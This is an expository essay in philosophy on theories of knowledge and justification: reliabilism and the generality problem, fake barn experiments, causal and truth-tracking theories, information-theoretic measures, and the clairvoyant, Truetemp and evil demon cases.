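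On Lyons's theory, Henry's process is of the same type inside the district and outside it. That is a reasonable result for justification, since Goldman noted that Henry's evidence is the same in both versions. But it doesn't explain why the fronts might deprive him of knowledge. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) mentions two ways of choosing the situations in which to measure reliability. We could use situations close to the believer's own, where the fronts probably count, or situations that are normal for the process, where they probably don't.

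Beddor also describes safety, a condition that many philosophers place on knowledge. A belief is safe if it is true in all the most similar possible situations in which the person forms it by the same method. Henry's belief is unsafe if a situation in which he looks at a front further along the road is similar enough. We then have to decide how similar a situation must be instead of how common fronts are, and Goldman's example of fronts in Sweden is equally hard to judge by either standard.

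### Common sense, and a problem for everyone

Other philosophers have tried to let ordinary people choose the type. Erik Olsson does this in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (2016), using the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work from the 1970s on how people name things. Most people shown a Labrador call it a dog, rather than an animal or a Labrador. In one of Rosch's studies, at least 530 of 540 answers used the same word at this middle level. Olsson suggests that people may agree similarly about how someone arrived at a belief.

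Martin Jönsson tested this in 2013 by showing people film clips in which characters reached various conclusions and asking how the characters had reached them. The viewers tended to choose the same verbs, even though no wording in the clips guided them. They also estimated how reliable each character's process was, and these estimates correlated with their judgements of whether the character's belief was justified.

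This is good evidence that people connect justification with reliability, as reliabilists claim. But agreeing on a verb may not be enough to identify the right type. Conee and Feldman point out that a quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden but not the belief that it has a particular number of leaves, though "saw" would be the natural verb for both. People can also be wrong about which process someone used. In another of their examples, Jones thinks that Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in bad light, when in fact she recognised its song. Whether Smith's belief is justified depends on the song, whatever Jones thinks. And when viewers call a process such as seeing reliable, they must have a range of situations in mind. Someone who imagines Henry on an ordinary road will estimate its reliability differently from someone who imagines him among the fronts.

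A different reply, from Michael Bishop, is that every plausible theory of justification faces a version of the generality problem, not just reliabilism. He argues that people sometimes justify a belief by pointing out that they reasoned in a reliable way. Any theory that accepts this as a justification has to explain why the reliability of that type of reasoning matters, rather than the reliability of the countless other types the same episode belongs to. Conee responds to this argument in *The specificity of the generality problem*.

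Goldman's more recent reply is that the problem isn't confined to epistemology. Suppose Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots, using roughly the same technique each time. A friend who watches her can conclude that she has a fairly reliable way of shooting, without being able to describe her grip or aim. Goldman infers that we can correctly call a process reliable without specifying its type in any detail.

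That seems right, but the example works because Geraldine always plays at her local gym, so it's clear which conditions count. If she moved to a windy outdoor court, her friend would have to decide whether the 80% still applied. Henry has just made a similar move by driving into an area full of barn façades. If every theory of justification has the generality problem, that is a reason not to reject reliabilism in favour of a rival, but we still need a way to fill in the probabilities.

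### Do people think Henry knows?

The case counts against a theory only if Henry lacks knowledge, and not everyone agrees that he does. The philosopher William Lycan has defended a view on which Henry knows. To find out what members of the public think, Colaço and colleagues recruited 234 people in the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, and in parks in New York City, and kept the 169 who correctly answered two questions about the story.

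In their version, a tornado has destroyed most of the buildings in an area, and the townspeople have put up house façades to keep tourists coming. Gerald drives through and points out a cow and a house, both real. Some participants read that he had not yet passed any façades, and others that he had already passed many. Some rated whether he knew he had seen a cow, and others whether he knew he had seen a house, on a scale from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows").

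| Average rating | Cow | House |
|---|---|---|
| Gerald has passed no façades | 5.05 | 4.11 |
| Gerald has passed many façades | 5.19 | 4.51 |
| Participants aged 30 or under | 4.93 | 4.89 |
| Participants over 30 | 5.34 | 3.64 |

Participants were less willing to say that Gerald knew about the house than about the cow, but on average they still leaned towards saying he knew. Whether he had already passed façades made no detectable difference. Older participants were more doubtful that he knew about the house, while younger ones judged the two cases almost alike.

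Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021), in *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, report that three earlier attempts to reproduce the age difference had failed, and theirs failed too. They used the version in which Gerald has passed many façades. They analysed answers from 348 people in the United States, all recruited online, none with a philosophy degree. Of these, 65.8% said that Gerald knew he had seen a house, and the figure was the same above and below the median age of 35. It was 72.2% among women and 59.8% among men. A picture of the scene helped more people pass the comprehension questions but didn't significantly change the answers about knowledge.

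These majorities might mean that most people judge Gerald by how well he recognises houses in general, but another result from Bergenholtz and colleagues makes that less certain. They asked 225 of the participants whether Gerald knew that he had seen *more than one* real house. The researchers intended the correct answer to be no, since the other houses were façades, but 29.3% said yes. Some people may think that a person knows whatever seems true to them. Others may have given the answer Gerald would give. In either case, their answers are poor evidence about which situations matter for knowledge.

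The proportion of fakes may matter more than these experiments suggest. In a 2010 study by Wright, most people denied knowledge when they read the barn case after a clear case of knowledge or a clear case of ignorance. In Wright's story, every barn except one was fake. Colaço and colleagues suggest that this made luck's role more obvious than in their own story, which leaves the number of surviving houses vague.

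Bergenholtz and colleagues caution that people from other cultures might answer differently. Researchers disagree about how much such judgements vary. In Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Joshua Knobe argues that patterns first found among Western adults have repeatedly turned up in other cultures and in young children. Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich, who both worked on the tornado study, give more weight to the differences. Knobe's argument is general and does not establish what people elsewhere would say about Henry.

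### The processor and its surroundings

Information theory offers another way to set the surroundings aside. Shannon described a communication channel by the probability of each output given each input, and treated the source, which determines how often each input occurs, separately. Mutual information depends on both the channel and the source. Henry's channel is the same everywhere. Barns and fronts both produce the belief "barn", and fields produce "no barn". Lyons's types describe channels in this sense, whereas the district and the longer drive are different sources.

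Shannon also defined a channel's capacity, which is the most mutual information it can provide with any source. Capacity depends only on the channel, so it doesn't measure how well a processor works in its actual surroundings. Henry's capacity is 1 bit, which he would reach in countryside with no façades, where half the scenes he passed were barns and half were fields. His capacity is still 1 bit when everything around him is papier-mâché, because capacity measures a processor in the surroundings that suit it best. If we instead took the surroundings that suited a processor worst, every processor would score zero, because a source that never varies provides nothing to learn.

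Mutual information inherits the generality problem, because we still have to decide how broad the range of situations should be, and what to include in it, before we can calculate anything. Whether the resulting probabilities are objective is a further question. But with this measure, nobody can make a process look informative by describing it more and more precisely. If we narrow the type until it covers only repeated looks at the one real barn, the truth ratio rises to 100%, but the mutual information falls to zero.

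In practice, we often choose which situations to consider according to what we want to know. Someone who plans to store hay in the building Henry has just pointed out should use the figures for this district, where one apparent barn in ten is real. An employer looking for someone to count barns across the whole country should use the figures for the longer drive, which give good reason to hire Henry.

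## The lava field: correlation, cause and dependence

The barn that Henry saw did cause his belief. Goldman's earlier theory, in *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967), was based on that kind of connection. In its best-known example, someone finds solidified lava around the countryside and concludes that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. The mountain did erupt, but afterwards a man removed all the lava. A century later another man, who knew nothing of the volcano, put lava there to make it look as if there had been one. The conclusion is true and the evidence for it is good, but Goldman denies that the person knows it, because the eruption did not cause the belief.

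He explained Gettier's cases in the same way. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a town at random and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones's car turns out to be rented, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Brown's whereabouts make the belief true and have nothing to do with why Smith holds it. A letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark would have supplied the missing link. Goldman therefore proposed that a person knows an empirical fact if and only if the fact is causally connected in an "appropriate" way with their believing it. (He thought the traditional definition was adequate for non-empirical truths.)

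Goldman's theory has one clear advantage over mutual information: it doesn't need an ensemble, only the facts about what happened in this one place. Whether the planted lava carries information about the eruption depends on which lava fields we count. If nearly all lava comes from volcanoes, a lava field is excellent evidence of an eruption, and a rare forgery hardly changes the mutual information. If we count only places where someone has spread lava whether or not the mountain erupted, the mutual information is zero.

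### Knowing what has not happened yet

If a fact had to cause the belief in it, nobody could know anything about the future. Goldman avoids this by allowing the fact and the belief to have a common cause. On Sunday, T tells S that he intends to go downtown on Monday. S believes him, and T goes. T's intention caused both the trip and S's belief, so S can know on Sunday that T will go. The same pattern covers some knowledge of the past. Goldman remembers a fire in his fireplace last night and infers that smoke came out of the chimney. The fire caused both the smoke and his belief, though the smoke had no effect on the belief.

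Now suppose T changes his mind on Sunday night, and on Monday kidnappers force him downtown at gunpoint. S's belief is still true, and T did have the intention, but the intention didn't lead to the trip. Goldman says S did not know.

Mutual information does not distinguish these arrangements. Suppose that T intends to go downtown on half of all Mondays and always tells S truthfully whether he intends to go. He goes on 90% of the Mondays when he intended to, and on 10% of the others. S's beliefs and T's trips then have the same four probabilities as the good observer's beliefs and the shoelaces, so they also share 0.531 bits. The figure would be the same if the belief caused the fact. Suppose a nervous speaker expects half of her talks to go badly, and the expectation spoils 90% of those talks, while 10% of the others go badly. Goldman's list of appropriate connections covers the shoelaces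 and the trip, but not the nervous speaker.

The list consists of perception, memory, causal chains that the believer correctly reconstructs by well-supported inferences, and combinations of these. The reconstruction must be correct because of cases where the causal chain is unbroken but odd. Suppose a reporter sees something happen, but a misprint makes the newspaper deny it. A reader overlooks the word "not" and so correctly believes that it happened. The event caused the belief, but Goldman says the reader doesn't know it happened, because the reader is wrong about how the event led to the belief.

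A believer needs to reconstruct only the important links, not every detail, and Goldman admits that it is hard to say which links are important. Suppose the second man in the lava story had read about the eruption in an old chronicle and put the lava back exactly where it had been. The eruption would then be a cause of the belief again, and the lava would depend on the eruption. But the person who finds the lava would still think that it flowed there by itself, and the theory does not settle whether that mistake matters.

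Goldman doesn't define perception or memory either. He identifies them by pointing to standard examples and leaves the details to scientists. He deliberately keeps the list open. If researchers proved that extrasensory perception worked, he says, we might decide to count its results as knowledge. This is a sensible policy, but it means we decide which causal connections are appropriate partly by judging which ones yield knowledge. "Processed correctly" in Yudkowsky's essay has the same problem. *Gettiering Goldman* (2011) argues that justified true beliefs can have the causal connection and still clearly not be knowledge, and that attempts to save the theory are unsatisfactory.

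### Bread in Britain and the sea in Venice

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two kinds of event are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation should disappear once we take that cause into account. For example, if we already know what T intended, S's belief gives us no more information about whether T went. In the notation of information theory, I(B;T|C) = 0, where C is the common cause. This test can't identify common causes by itself, because a link in the middle of a causal chain also passes it. Once we know what light reached the observer's eye, the state of the laces gives us no more information about the belief.

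Elliott Sober's *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001) argues that the principle is false. If two quantities both rise steadily for unrelated reasons, they will be correlated without any common cause. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, a reassessment of the argument, reproduces Sober's illustrative figures:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
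| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Price of bread in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 11.625 |

British bread prices and the Venetian sea level are both below average in the first four years and above average in the last four. Knowing whether bread prices are above average therefore gives 1 bit of information about whether the sea level is, which is enough to settle the question. Someone who used bread prices to judge whether the sea level was above average would have been right every year.

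Philosophers have tried to explain the example away. Kevin Hoover distinguishes an association in a sample from a correlation, which belongs to the probability model behind the sample, and argues that no single model covers both series. If Hoover is right, the 1 bit describes only those eight pairs of numbers. San Pedro accepts the distinction but sees no reason why one model could not cover both. He also cites a theorem by Hofer-Szabó and colleagues, which shows that for any finite set of correlations we can enlarge the probability model to include events that pass Reichenbach's test. Critics can object that such an event may be a formal device with no physical meaning, but San Pedro thinks this objection can be answered. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems with attempts to show that the example only appears to conflict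 with the principle, and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences.

For a theory of knowledge, the source of the shared information matters more than whether Reichenbach's principle holds. Here the source is the two trends. If we look instead at the year-to-year rises, the sea level had only one unusually large rise, between years 4 and 5. The price of bread had three in the seven intervals, one of them in the same interval as the sea level's. That overlap would happen by chance three times in seven.

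A person who had lost track of the date but already knew about both trends could still use the price of bread to work out the sea level. If bread costs 20, it must be year 8, when the sea is high. But that person would get only the date from the price, and would have learned about the sea from people who had measured it.

### Why "links of cause and effect"

*What is Evidence?* has two definitions of evidence that give different results for this example. The technical definition requires only mutual information, so the price of bread is evidence about the sea for anyone who doesn't know the year. The price doesn't meet the plain definition, which requires entanglement "by links of cause and effect".

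The plain version has a practical advantage, because knowing the causes tells us when a correlation will last. If someone reties the laces, the observer's belief will change too. If engineers build a barrier that keeps the sea out of Venice, the price of bread won't be affected, and anyone who uses it to judge the water level there will start to be wrong. Common causes fall between these two cases. If T's intention changes before they talk on Sunday, S will hear about it, but if T's car breaks down on Monday, S won't.

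A causal link is not enough either, since entering any number makes Yudkowsky's lottery machine beep, whether the number wins or not.

Yudkowsky applies the same idea to reasoning. In his example, one of two sealed boxes at an auction contains a diamond, and there are various signs of which one. Boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, for example. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a clever arguer. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign in favour of B, leaving out those in favour of A. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs, works out what they imply, and only then writes at the bottom that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond.

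Suppose that each box is equally likely to contain the diamond, and that the inquirer is well calibrated and always ends up 85% confident in one box. The inquirer's conclusions then carry 1 − h(0.85) ≈ 0.39 bits about where the diamond is. The arguer's conclusion depends only on which owner paid more. It carries no information if the owners don't understand the signs, and 0.03 bits if they understand them slightly, so that the diamond's owner wins the bidding 60% of the time. The arguer writes the argument above the conclusion afterwards, so it can't change this figure. The blue stamp is still evidence, and a careful reader could use it while allowing for what the arguer left out, but it didn't influence the arguer's conclusion.

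People can argue themselves into a conclusion they already want, as a paid arguer would for a client. Yudkowsky's example is a driver who hears the brakes squeal, doesn't want to pay for new ones, and looks for reasons why the car might not need them. Goldman's later theory of justification treats such cases similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sharon, who justifiably believes some premises that entail a conclusion, but believes the conclusion because she hopes it is true. Her belief is not justified, because her good reasons did not produce it.

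### Tracking the truth

In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a theory that states the dependence directly, without mentioning causes. For a person to know that p, p must be true and the person must believe it. Two conditionals must also hold:

1. If p were not true, the person would not believe p.
2. If p were true, the person would believe p.

Philosophers call beliefs that meet the first condition *sensitive*. The second concerns slightly different circumstances in which p would still be true. A belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth. The three kinds of connection give different results in the cases so far:

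| Case | Mutual information over many occasions | Causal connection on this occasion | Would the belief (or beep) have been absent if the fact had been? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing untied laces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planted lava | Depends on which lava fields we count | No | No |
| T goes downtown as planned | Yes | Yes, a common cause | Depends on why T would have stayed at home |
| Kidnappers take T downtown | Yes | No | No |
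| Sea level inferred from bread prices | Yes, while the trends last | No | No |
| Machine that beeps at every lottery number | No | Yes | No |

The planned trip is a difficult case for Nozick. If T had stayed at home because he never meant to go, S would not have believed he was going, but if T's car had broken down, S would have believed it anyway. A common reading of such conditionals keeps the past fixed and changes as little as possible, which favours the breakdown as the reason T stayed at home. S would then fail Nozick's first condition, although Goldman's verdict that S knew seems reasonable.

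Sherrilyn Roush replaced the conditionals with probabilities. Arló-Costa (2006), in *Tracking Truth*, a review of Roush's book of the same name, gives the conditions, where b stands for the person's believing p:

P(b | p) > 0.95 and P(not-b | not-p) > 0.95

Dretske's condition uses the probability of the fact given the signal, while Roush uses the probability of the belief given the fact or its absence. Her two probabilities describe what Shannon called the channel, so they don't change when the fact becomes rarer or more common. The probability of the fact given the signal does change, and so does a process's truth ratio.

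Roush (2020), in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, compares two factory inspectors. One in a thousand widgets is defective. The first inspector approves every widget without looking. The second uses a detector that is wrong about one widget in a thousand, whether the widget is good or bad. Both are right 99.9% of the time, but the first approves every defective widget and the second only 0.1% of them. In a batch of 10,000 widgets, half of them defective, the first will make 5,000 mistakes and the second about ten. Mutual information supports Roush's distinction. At the original defect rate, the first inspector provides none and the second provides about 0.0094 of the available 0.0114 bits.

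She uses this to explain why courts are reluctant to convict people on statistics alone. Suppose a blurred video shows 24 of 25 prisoners attacking a guard, and nobody can tell which one stood aside. Someone who believes each prisoner is guilty will be right 96% of the time, but will certainly be wrong about the innocent one. *Tracking the Evidence* makes a similar point about a fair lottery. The belief that a given ticket will lose does not track the truth, because people would believe the same of the winning ticket.

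Roush's conditions have the opposite weakness when the fact is rare. If the test for the disease that affects one person in 1,000 gave 96% of healthy people a negative result instead of 95%, someone who believed every result would now meet both conditions, since 99% of ill people get a positive result. In a population of 100,000, this person would believe that 4,095 people are ill and be right about 99 of them. Under the conditions as stated, all 99 true beliefs are knowledge, although the same evidence leads to a false belief about forty times as often. Dretske's theory and process reliabilism both avoid this result.

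In *The Difference between Knowledge and Understanding*, Roush (2017) accepts that some Gettier cases count as knowledge on her theory. She argues that people in such cases lack an understanding of why their belief is true.

In Roush's *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Survival*, a person plays a game against Nature, who makes p true or false. The person does better by believing p when it is true and by not believing it when it is false. With Roush's illustrative payoffs, the four possible strategies rank as follows (the last column assumes that p is true half the time):

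| Strategy | Payoff | Mutual information with p, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Believe p only when it is true | 4 | 1 |
| Never believe p | 1 | 0 |
| Always believe p | −2 | 0 |
| Believe p only when it is false | −5 | 1 |

Roush proves that tracking is the only strategy that no rival can displace once it is widespread in a population. Always being wrong is the strategy with the worst payoff, but it carries as much information as the best one.

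Roush's conditions require no causal connection and no process of forming beliefs. "Magic could be the truthmaker," she writes, if magic existed, although human beings can meet the conditions only through means such as eyes, instruments and witnesses. Accidental correlations therefore become a problem again. Over Sober's eight years, the person who checks bread prices believes that the sea is high whenever it is and never when it isn't, so both probabilities are 1. Nozick's first conditional rules this person out, because a lower sea would not have made bread cheaper. Roush can reply that her full definition covers a set of probability functions, including some on which the two trends diverge. But then we have to decide which functions belong in the set, much as we had to decide which barns to count. Arló-Costa objects more generally that conditional probabilities follow a different logic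 from Nozick's conditionals, and that Roush never conclusively says whose probabilities they are.

### From causes to discrimination

When Goldman gave up the causal requirement in 1976 because of the fake barns, he also gave another example. Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly takes her to be Judy, but he can't tell her from her identical twin, Trudy. Judy caused his belief in the ordinary way, and Trudy would have caused the same one. If Sam meets each twin equally often and always thinks she is Judy, his beliefs carry no information about which twin he has met, even though the twin he meets causes his belief each time.

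A causal chain shows where a belief came from, but not what else could have produced it. Goldman doubts that an animal's being a dog causes us to see a dog, because the light comes from the animal's surface and something else could have the same surface. Goldman's emphasis on discrimination also explains why people say that an automatic door "knows" someone is coming. The door can tell whether something is there, but it would be odd to say that it has good reasons.

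Goldman doesn't think the ability to discriminate is always enough for knowledge. Suppose Sam falls and hits his head, and from then on he takes a woman to be Judy only if she has a mole over her left eye. By coincidence, Judy develops such a mole that day. Sam can now always tell the twins apart, though he doesn't realise how he does it. Goldman doubts that Sam knows Judy when he sees her, so he adds that the tendency to form the belief must have an "appropriate genesis", and admits that this leaves the problem unresolved. Under Roush's conditions, Sam does know which twin he is seeing, from the day of his fall.

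## The clairvoyant and the deceived brain: reliability and reasons

After the blow to his head, Sam can tell Judy from Trudy without realising how he does it. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour used a purer case of this kind against reliabilism. Norman is a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable on certain subjects. He has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York City, though he has no other evidence about where the president is.

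BonJour argued that Norman's belief about the president's location is irrational whether or not Norman thinks he is clairvoyant. If he does, he has no reason to think so, and his belief about the president depends on that unsupported belief. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to dismiss the belief as a hunch.

In an example Keith Lehrer gave in 1990, a surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the figure. Truetemp is slightly puzzled about why he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts the thoughts without reflection and never checks a thermometer. He now thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says Truetemp surely does not know this.

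Truetemp is an excellent processor of evidence by the tests considered so far. If the temperature is equally likely to be any of 64 whole degrees and he is always right, his beliefs carry all 6 bits of information about it. They have no calibration error, the temperature causes them, and they would have been different if the temperature had been different. So if BonJour and Lehrer are right, information, correct decoding and a causal link are not enough for justification or knowledge, even together. Nobody denies that Truetemp's beliefs carry information, and a friend who knew about the implant could use them to tell the temperature.

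According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, Stewart Cohen and Lehrer presented an opposite case in 1983. Suppose a demon gives someone, whom Beddor calls Renée, exactly the experiences that an ordinary person has. She seems to see a coffee cup and believes that there is one in front of her, but there isn't, and perception in her world almost never leads to the truth. Many philosophers still think her belief is justified, because she responds to her experiences just as we do to ours. If they are right, neither reliability nor mutual information is necessary for justification. The case doesn't show that they are unnecessary for knowledge, because her belief about the cup is false and so isn't knowledge.

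Whether Renée really has no information depends on how the demon deceives her. A demon who wanted all her beliefs about the cup to be false would have to show her a cup whenever there was none and an empty table whenever there was one. Her experiences would then depend on the facts as closely as ours do, and her beliefs would carry as much information as those of the observer who is always wrong about shoelaces. Her beliefs carry no information about her surroundings only if the demon chooses her experiences without regard to those surroundings, or if the surroundings never vary. Even then, her beliefs carry plenty of information about what the demon has decided to show her.

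| | Information about the target | Reliable process | Justified? | Knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and Truetemp | Yes | Yes | Many say no | Many say no |
| Renée | None, if the demon ignores her surroundings | No | Many say yes | No |

Internalists can explain both sets of verdicts in the same way, since Renée has access to the same reasons as we do and Norman has access to none. Reliabilists must either explain the verdicts differently or reject some of them.

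### Whose world counts?

A reliabilist can keep the requirement of reliability but measure it in a world other than the believer's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that Juan Comesaña proposed in 2002, on which "Renée's belief is justified" has two readings. It can mean that her way of forming beliefs is reliable in her own world, which is false. It can also mean that her way of forming beliefs is reliable in the actual world, where we are discussing her, which is true if our own perception is reliable. In effect, the second reading credits Renée with the information that we would get from the same experiences, although she gets none from hers.

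The same idea seems to explain Norman's case, because in the actual world people who rely on hunches about distant events are usually wrong. It is less useful for Truetemp's. Nobody has ever had his implant, so it has no record in the actual world, and in the most similar possible situations where someone does have one, it works perfectly. Beddor also points out that perception is unreliable in the demon's world, so by the same standard the demon would speak truly if it said that our perceptual beliefs were unjustified. Defenders can reply that we have no firm intuitions about what demons may truly say.

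In 1986 Goldman proposed measuring reliability in "normal worlds", those that fit our general beliefs about what kinds of objects and events there are. We don't believe in deceiving demons or reliable clairvoyants, so on this account Renée's belief is justified and Norman's isn't. But our general beliefs might be unjustified, or they might be inconsistent, and no world fits inconsistent beliefs. And people who generally knew that a demon was deceiving them would have to count demon worlds as normal. Truetemp is again a problem, because we have no general beliefs about implants like his. Defining normal conditions by a process's purpose doesn't help either, since the surgeon built the device to measure temperature.

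Goldman later proposed that we react to the cases as we do because we learn which ways of forming beliefs are reliable and judge new cases by their resemblance to familiar ones. On this account, we approve of Renée's use of sight but not of Norman's power, which resembles extrasensory perception. Even if this correctly describes how people judge, it doesn't show that their judgments are right. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, finds it incomplete even as a description. If Truetemp's way of forming beliefs resembles no familiar one, good or bad, we might expect to have no clear reaction to it, rather than a negative one.

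### Excused, but not justified

Some philosophers deny that Renée is justified. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what they know. Renée knows much less about her surroundings than we do about ours, so on this view she has less evidence, even though her experiences are the same as ours. But *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) argues that radically different things can play the role of evidence in justifying beliefs. If so, Renée's evidence could differ from ours and still justify her beliefs.

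Those who deny that Renée is justified usually say that she has an excuse. Beddor illustrates this with a driver who is going 61 miles an hour where the limit is 60, but whose speedometer has just broken and shows 59. The driver is speeding but is not to blame. On this view, Renée's beliefs are likewise unjustified, but she is not to blame for holding them.

But Beddor thinks that when Renée seems to be sipping coffee, it would be wrong for her to believe that she is not sipping coffee or to have no opinion. So she seems to be believing what she ought to believe, not just to have an excuse. The view that she is only excused also implies that people who call her justified are confusing justification with blamelessness, and Beddor doubts that we have independent evidence of such a confusion.

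Jack Lyons finds something else to praise in Renée's beliefs. If she believes that she is drinking coffee and that birds are singing, and infers that both are true, her inference is conditionally reliable, because it would lead from true premises to a true conclusion. But this is no merit in her belief about the coffee, which she did not infer. It is also faint praise, because Ken, a character Beddor imagines, can earn it too. Ken believes that the moon is made of cheese and that techno is the highest form of art, and he can infer that both are true by the same process.

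Part of the disagreement may come from asking two different questions about Renée. The first is whether someone who wants to know what is on her table should rely on her, and they should not. The second is whether she should believe what her experiences suggest, and she should, because she has nothing else to go on. Mutual information helps to answer only the first question.

### Is Truetemp really reliable?

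Nagel argues that the stories of Norman and Truetemp are ambiguous, and that on their most natural reading the beliefs are not reliably formed. In Lehrer's story, the device first makes Truetemp think of a temperature, which is not yet a belief, and he then accepts the thought. In a later version of BonJour's story, a clairvoyant called Amanda also "generally accepts" the beliefs that occur to her.

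Nagel explains why this matters with a distinction from psychology. Some thinking is fast and automatic, such as recognising a friend's face, and we usually can't say how we did it. Other thinking, such as long division, is slow and controlled and works on what we are conscious of. When a strange thought occurs to us, we tend to switch to the slow kind and ask where the thought came from. How reliably we answer depends on having something relevant in mind, such as a memory of reading a thermometer. Truetemp has nothing relevant in mind but accepts the thought anyway, which is not generally reliable. If the device read five degrees too high, he might accept its readings just as readily. On this account, he is lucky that the device is accurate, and reliabilists can agree that his belief is unjustified.

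An internalist could change the story so that the device makes Truetemp accept its readings but switches off if it becomes inaccurate. Nagel replies that we would no longer recognise this as acceptance, which ordinarily works through what we are conscious of. The story could instead have Truetemp skip acceptance and form beliefs about the temperature as automatically as we recognise a face. These beliefs would be reliably formed, but Nagel thinks we can't trust our intuitions about them, because the story has made us self-conscious about where beliefs come from, and in that frame of mind we are bad at judging unreflective beliefs.

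BonJour's original description of Norman does not mention acceptance. But in arguing that Norman is irrational, BonJour asks why Norman *continues* to believe that the president is in New York. So his complaint may be about what Norman would do on reflection rather than how the belief arose.

Nagel's argument weakens these cases as counterexamples, but it relies on an answer to the generality problem. Truetemp's process is unreliable if we classify it as "accepting strange thoughts without a reason" and reliable if we classify it as "believing an accurate implant". His beliefs carry 6 bits of information across situations in which the implant works, and far less across situations in which he accepts whatever odd figures come to mind.

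### What other people say about Truetemp

Lehrer introduced Truetemp soon after discussing clear examples of knowledge. In *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) suspected that this order affects what readers think. They surveyed 228 students and excluded eight. In their version, a falling rock has rewired Charles's brain so that he is always right about the temperature, but he doesn't know he has this ability. Students rated the claim that he knows it is 71 degrees from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some first read a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemist has learned from a leading journal that two cleaning products make a poisonous gas. Others first read about a man who gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads and is right half the time.

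Students were less willing to say that Charles knew the temperature if they had first read about the chemist, and more willing if they had first read about the coin. Swain and colleagues concluded that philosophers should not treat such unstable intuitions as evidence. In 2010 Wright found a similar pattern using yes-or-no questions. After a clear case of knowledge, 40% of participants said that Charles knew, compared with 55% after a clear case of ignorance.

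*The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports three attempts to repeat the original result, one in Polish and two in English. None found an effect of order, though the paper does not treat this as decisive. Researchers then ran three much larger experiments online, leaving out people with philosophy degrees. The last experiment used Lehrer's story almost word for word.

| Experiment | Participants | Truetemp story alone | After a clear case of knowledge | After a clear case of ignorance |
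|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swain and colleagues: rock, scale of 1 to 5 | 220 in all | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Online: rock, scale of 1 to 5 | 1,626 | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Online: rock, share answering "knows" | 740 | 39% | 41% | 57% |
| Online: implant, share answering "knows" | 555 | 61% | 65% | 68% |

(Swain and colleagues' comparison uses only some of their 220 students. The experiment with 740 people also had a group who read about a barn among façades first, and 52% of them said that Charles knew.)

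Only the experiment with 740 people found a substantial effect, and the next one did not repeat it, so the order of the stories probably matters little. It matters more for Lehrer's argument that 61% of the people who read his own version by itself said that Charles knew the temperature, although Lehrer thought it obvious that he did not. But the form of the question may matter a great deal. People gave the same rock story an average of 3.61 out of 5, which is on the side of knowledge, yet only 39% said yes when they had to choose between yes and no. Participants were also judging knowledge, so their answers don't test BonJour's claim that Norman's belief is unjustified.

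### Ignoring evidence

Goldman also replied to BonJour that Norman does have evidence against his clairvoyance. If Norman had such a power, he would probably have noticed it by now, because beliefs would keep occurring to him for no apparent reason and turning out to be true. He has noticed no such pattern, and he ignores that evidence.

Beddor tests this by imagining Norman as a baby, who sees his mother leaning over the cot, hears the dog bark, and believes by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has not lived long enough to notice a lack of evidence for his power. Beddor is inclined to think that the baby's belief is justified, or at least in a better position than the adult's. This verdict supports Goldman's reply, though others may still feel that the baby's clairvoyance is worse than his eyesight.

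Lyons instead attributes the problem to the origin of Norman's power. He argues that a belief not inferred from other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and inborn constraints, as sight does. A member of an alien species that had evolved clairvoyance would pass this test, but Truetemp's implant fails it. Beddor objects that a member of such a species could be born without the power and gain it an hour later from radioactive waste. Her beliefs seem as justified as those of the rest of her species.

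Philosophers call evidence that takes away a belief's justification a *defeater*. In Beddor's example, Dina sees a red sculpture in a gallery and believes that it is red. Steph, who works there, tells her that the sculpture is white and lit by hidden red lights. Steph is wrong, but if Dina ignores her and keeps believing that the sculpture is red, her belief no longer seems justified. Yet the belief still comes from a reliable process, good eyesight in normal light.

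Goldman foresaw this problem in 1979 and added the condition that a belief is unjustified if the person could also have used another reliable process that would have led them not to hold it. He meant that people should use the evidence they already have, not that they must always look for more. Dina could have believed Steph, so her belief is unjustified under this condition.

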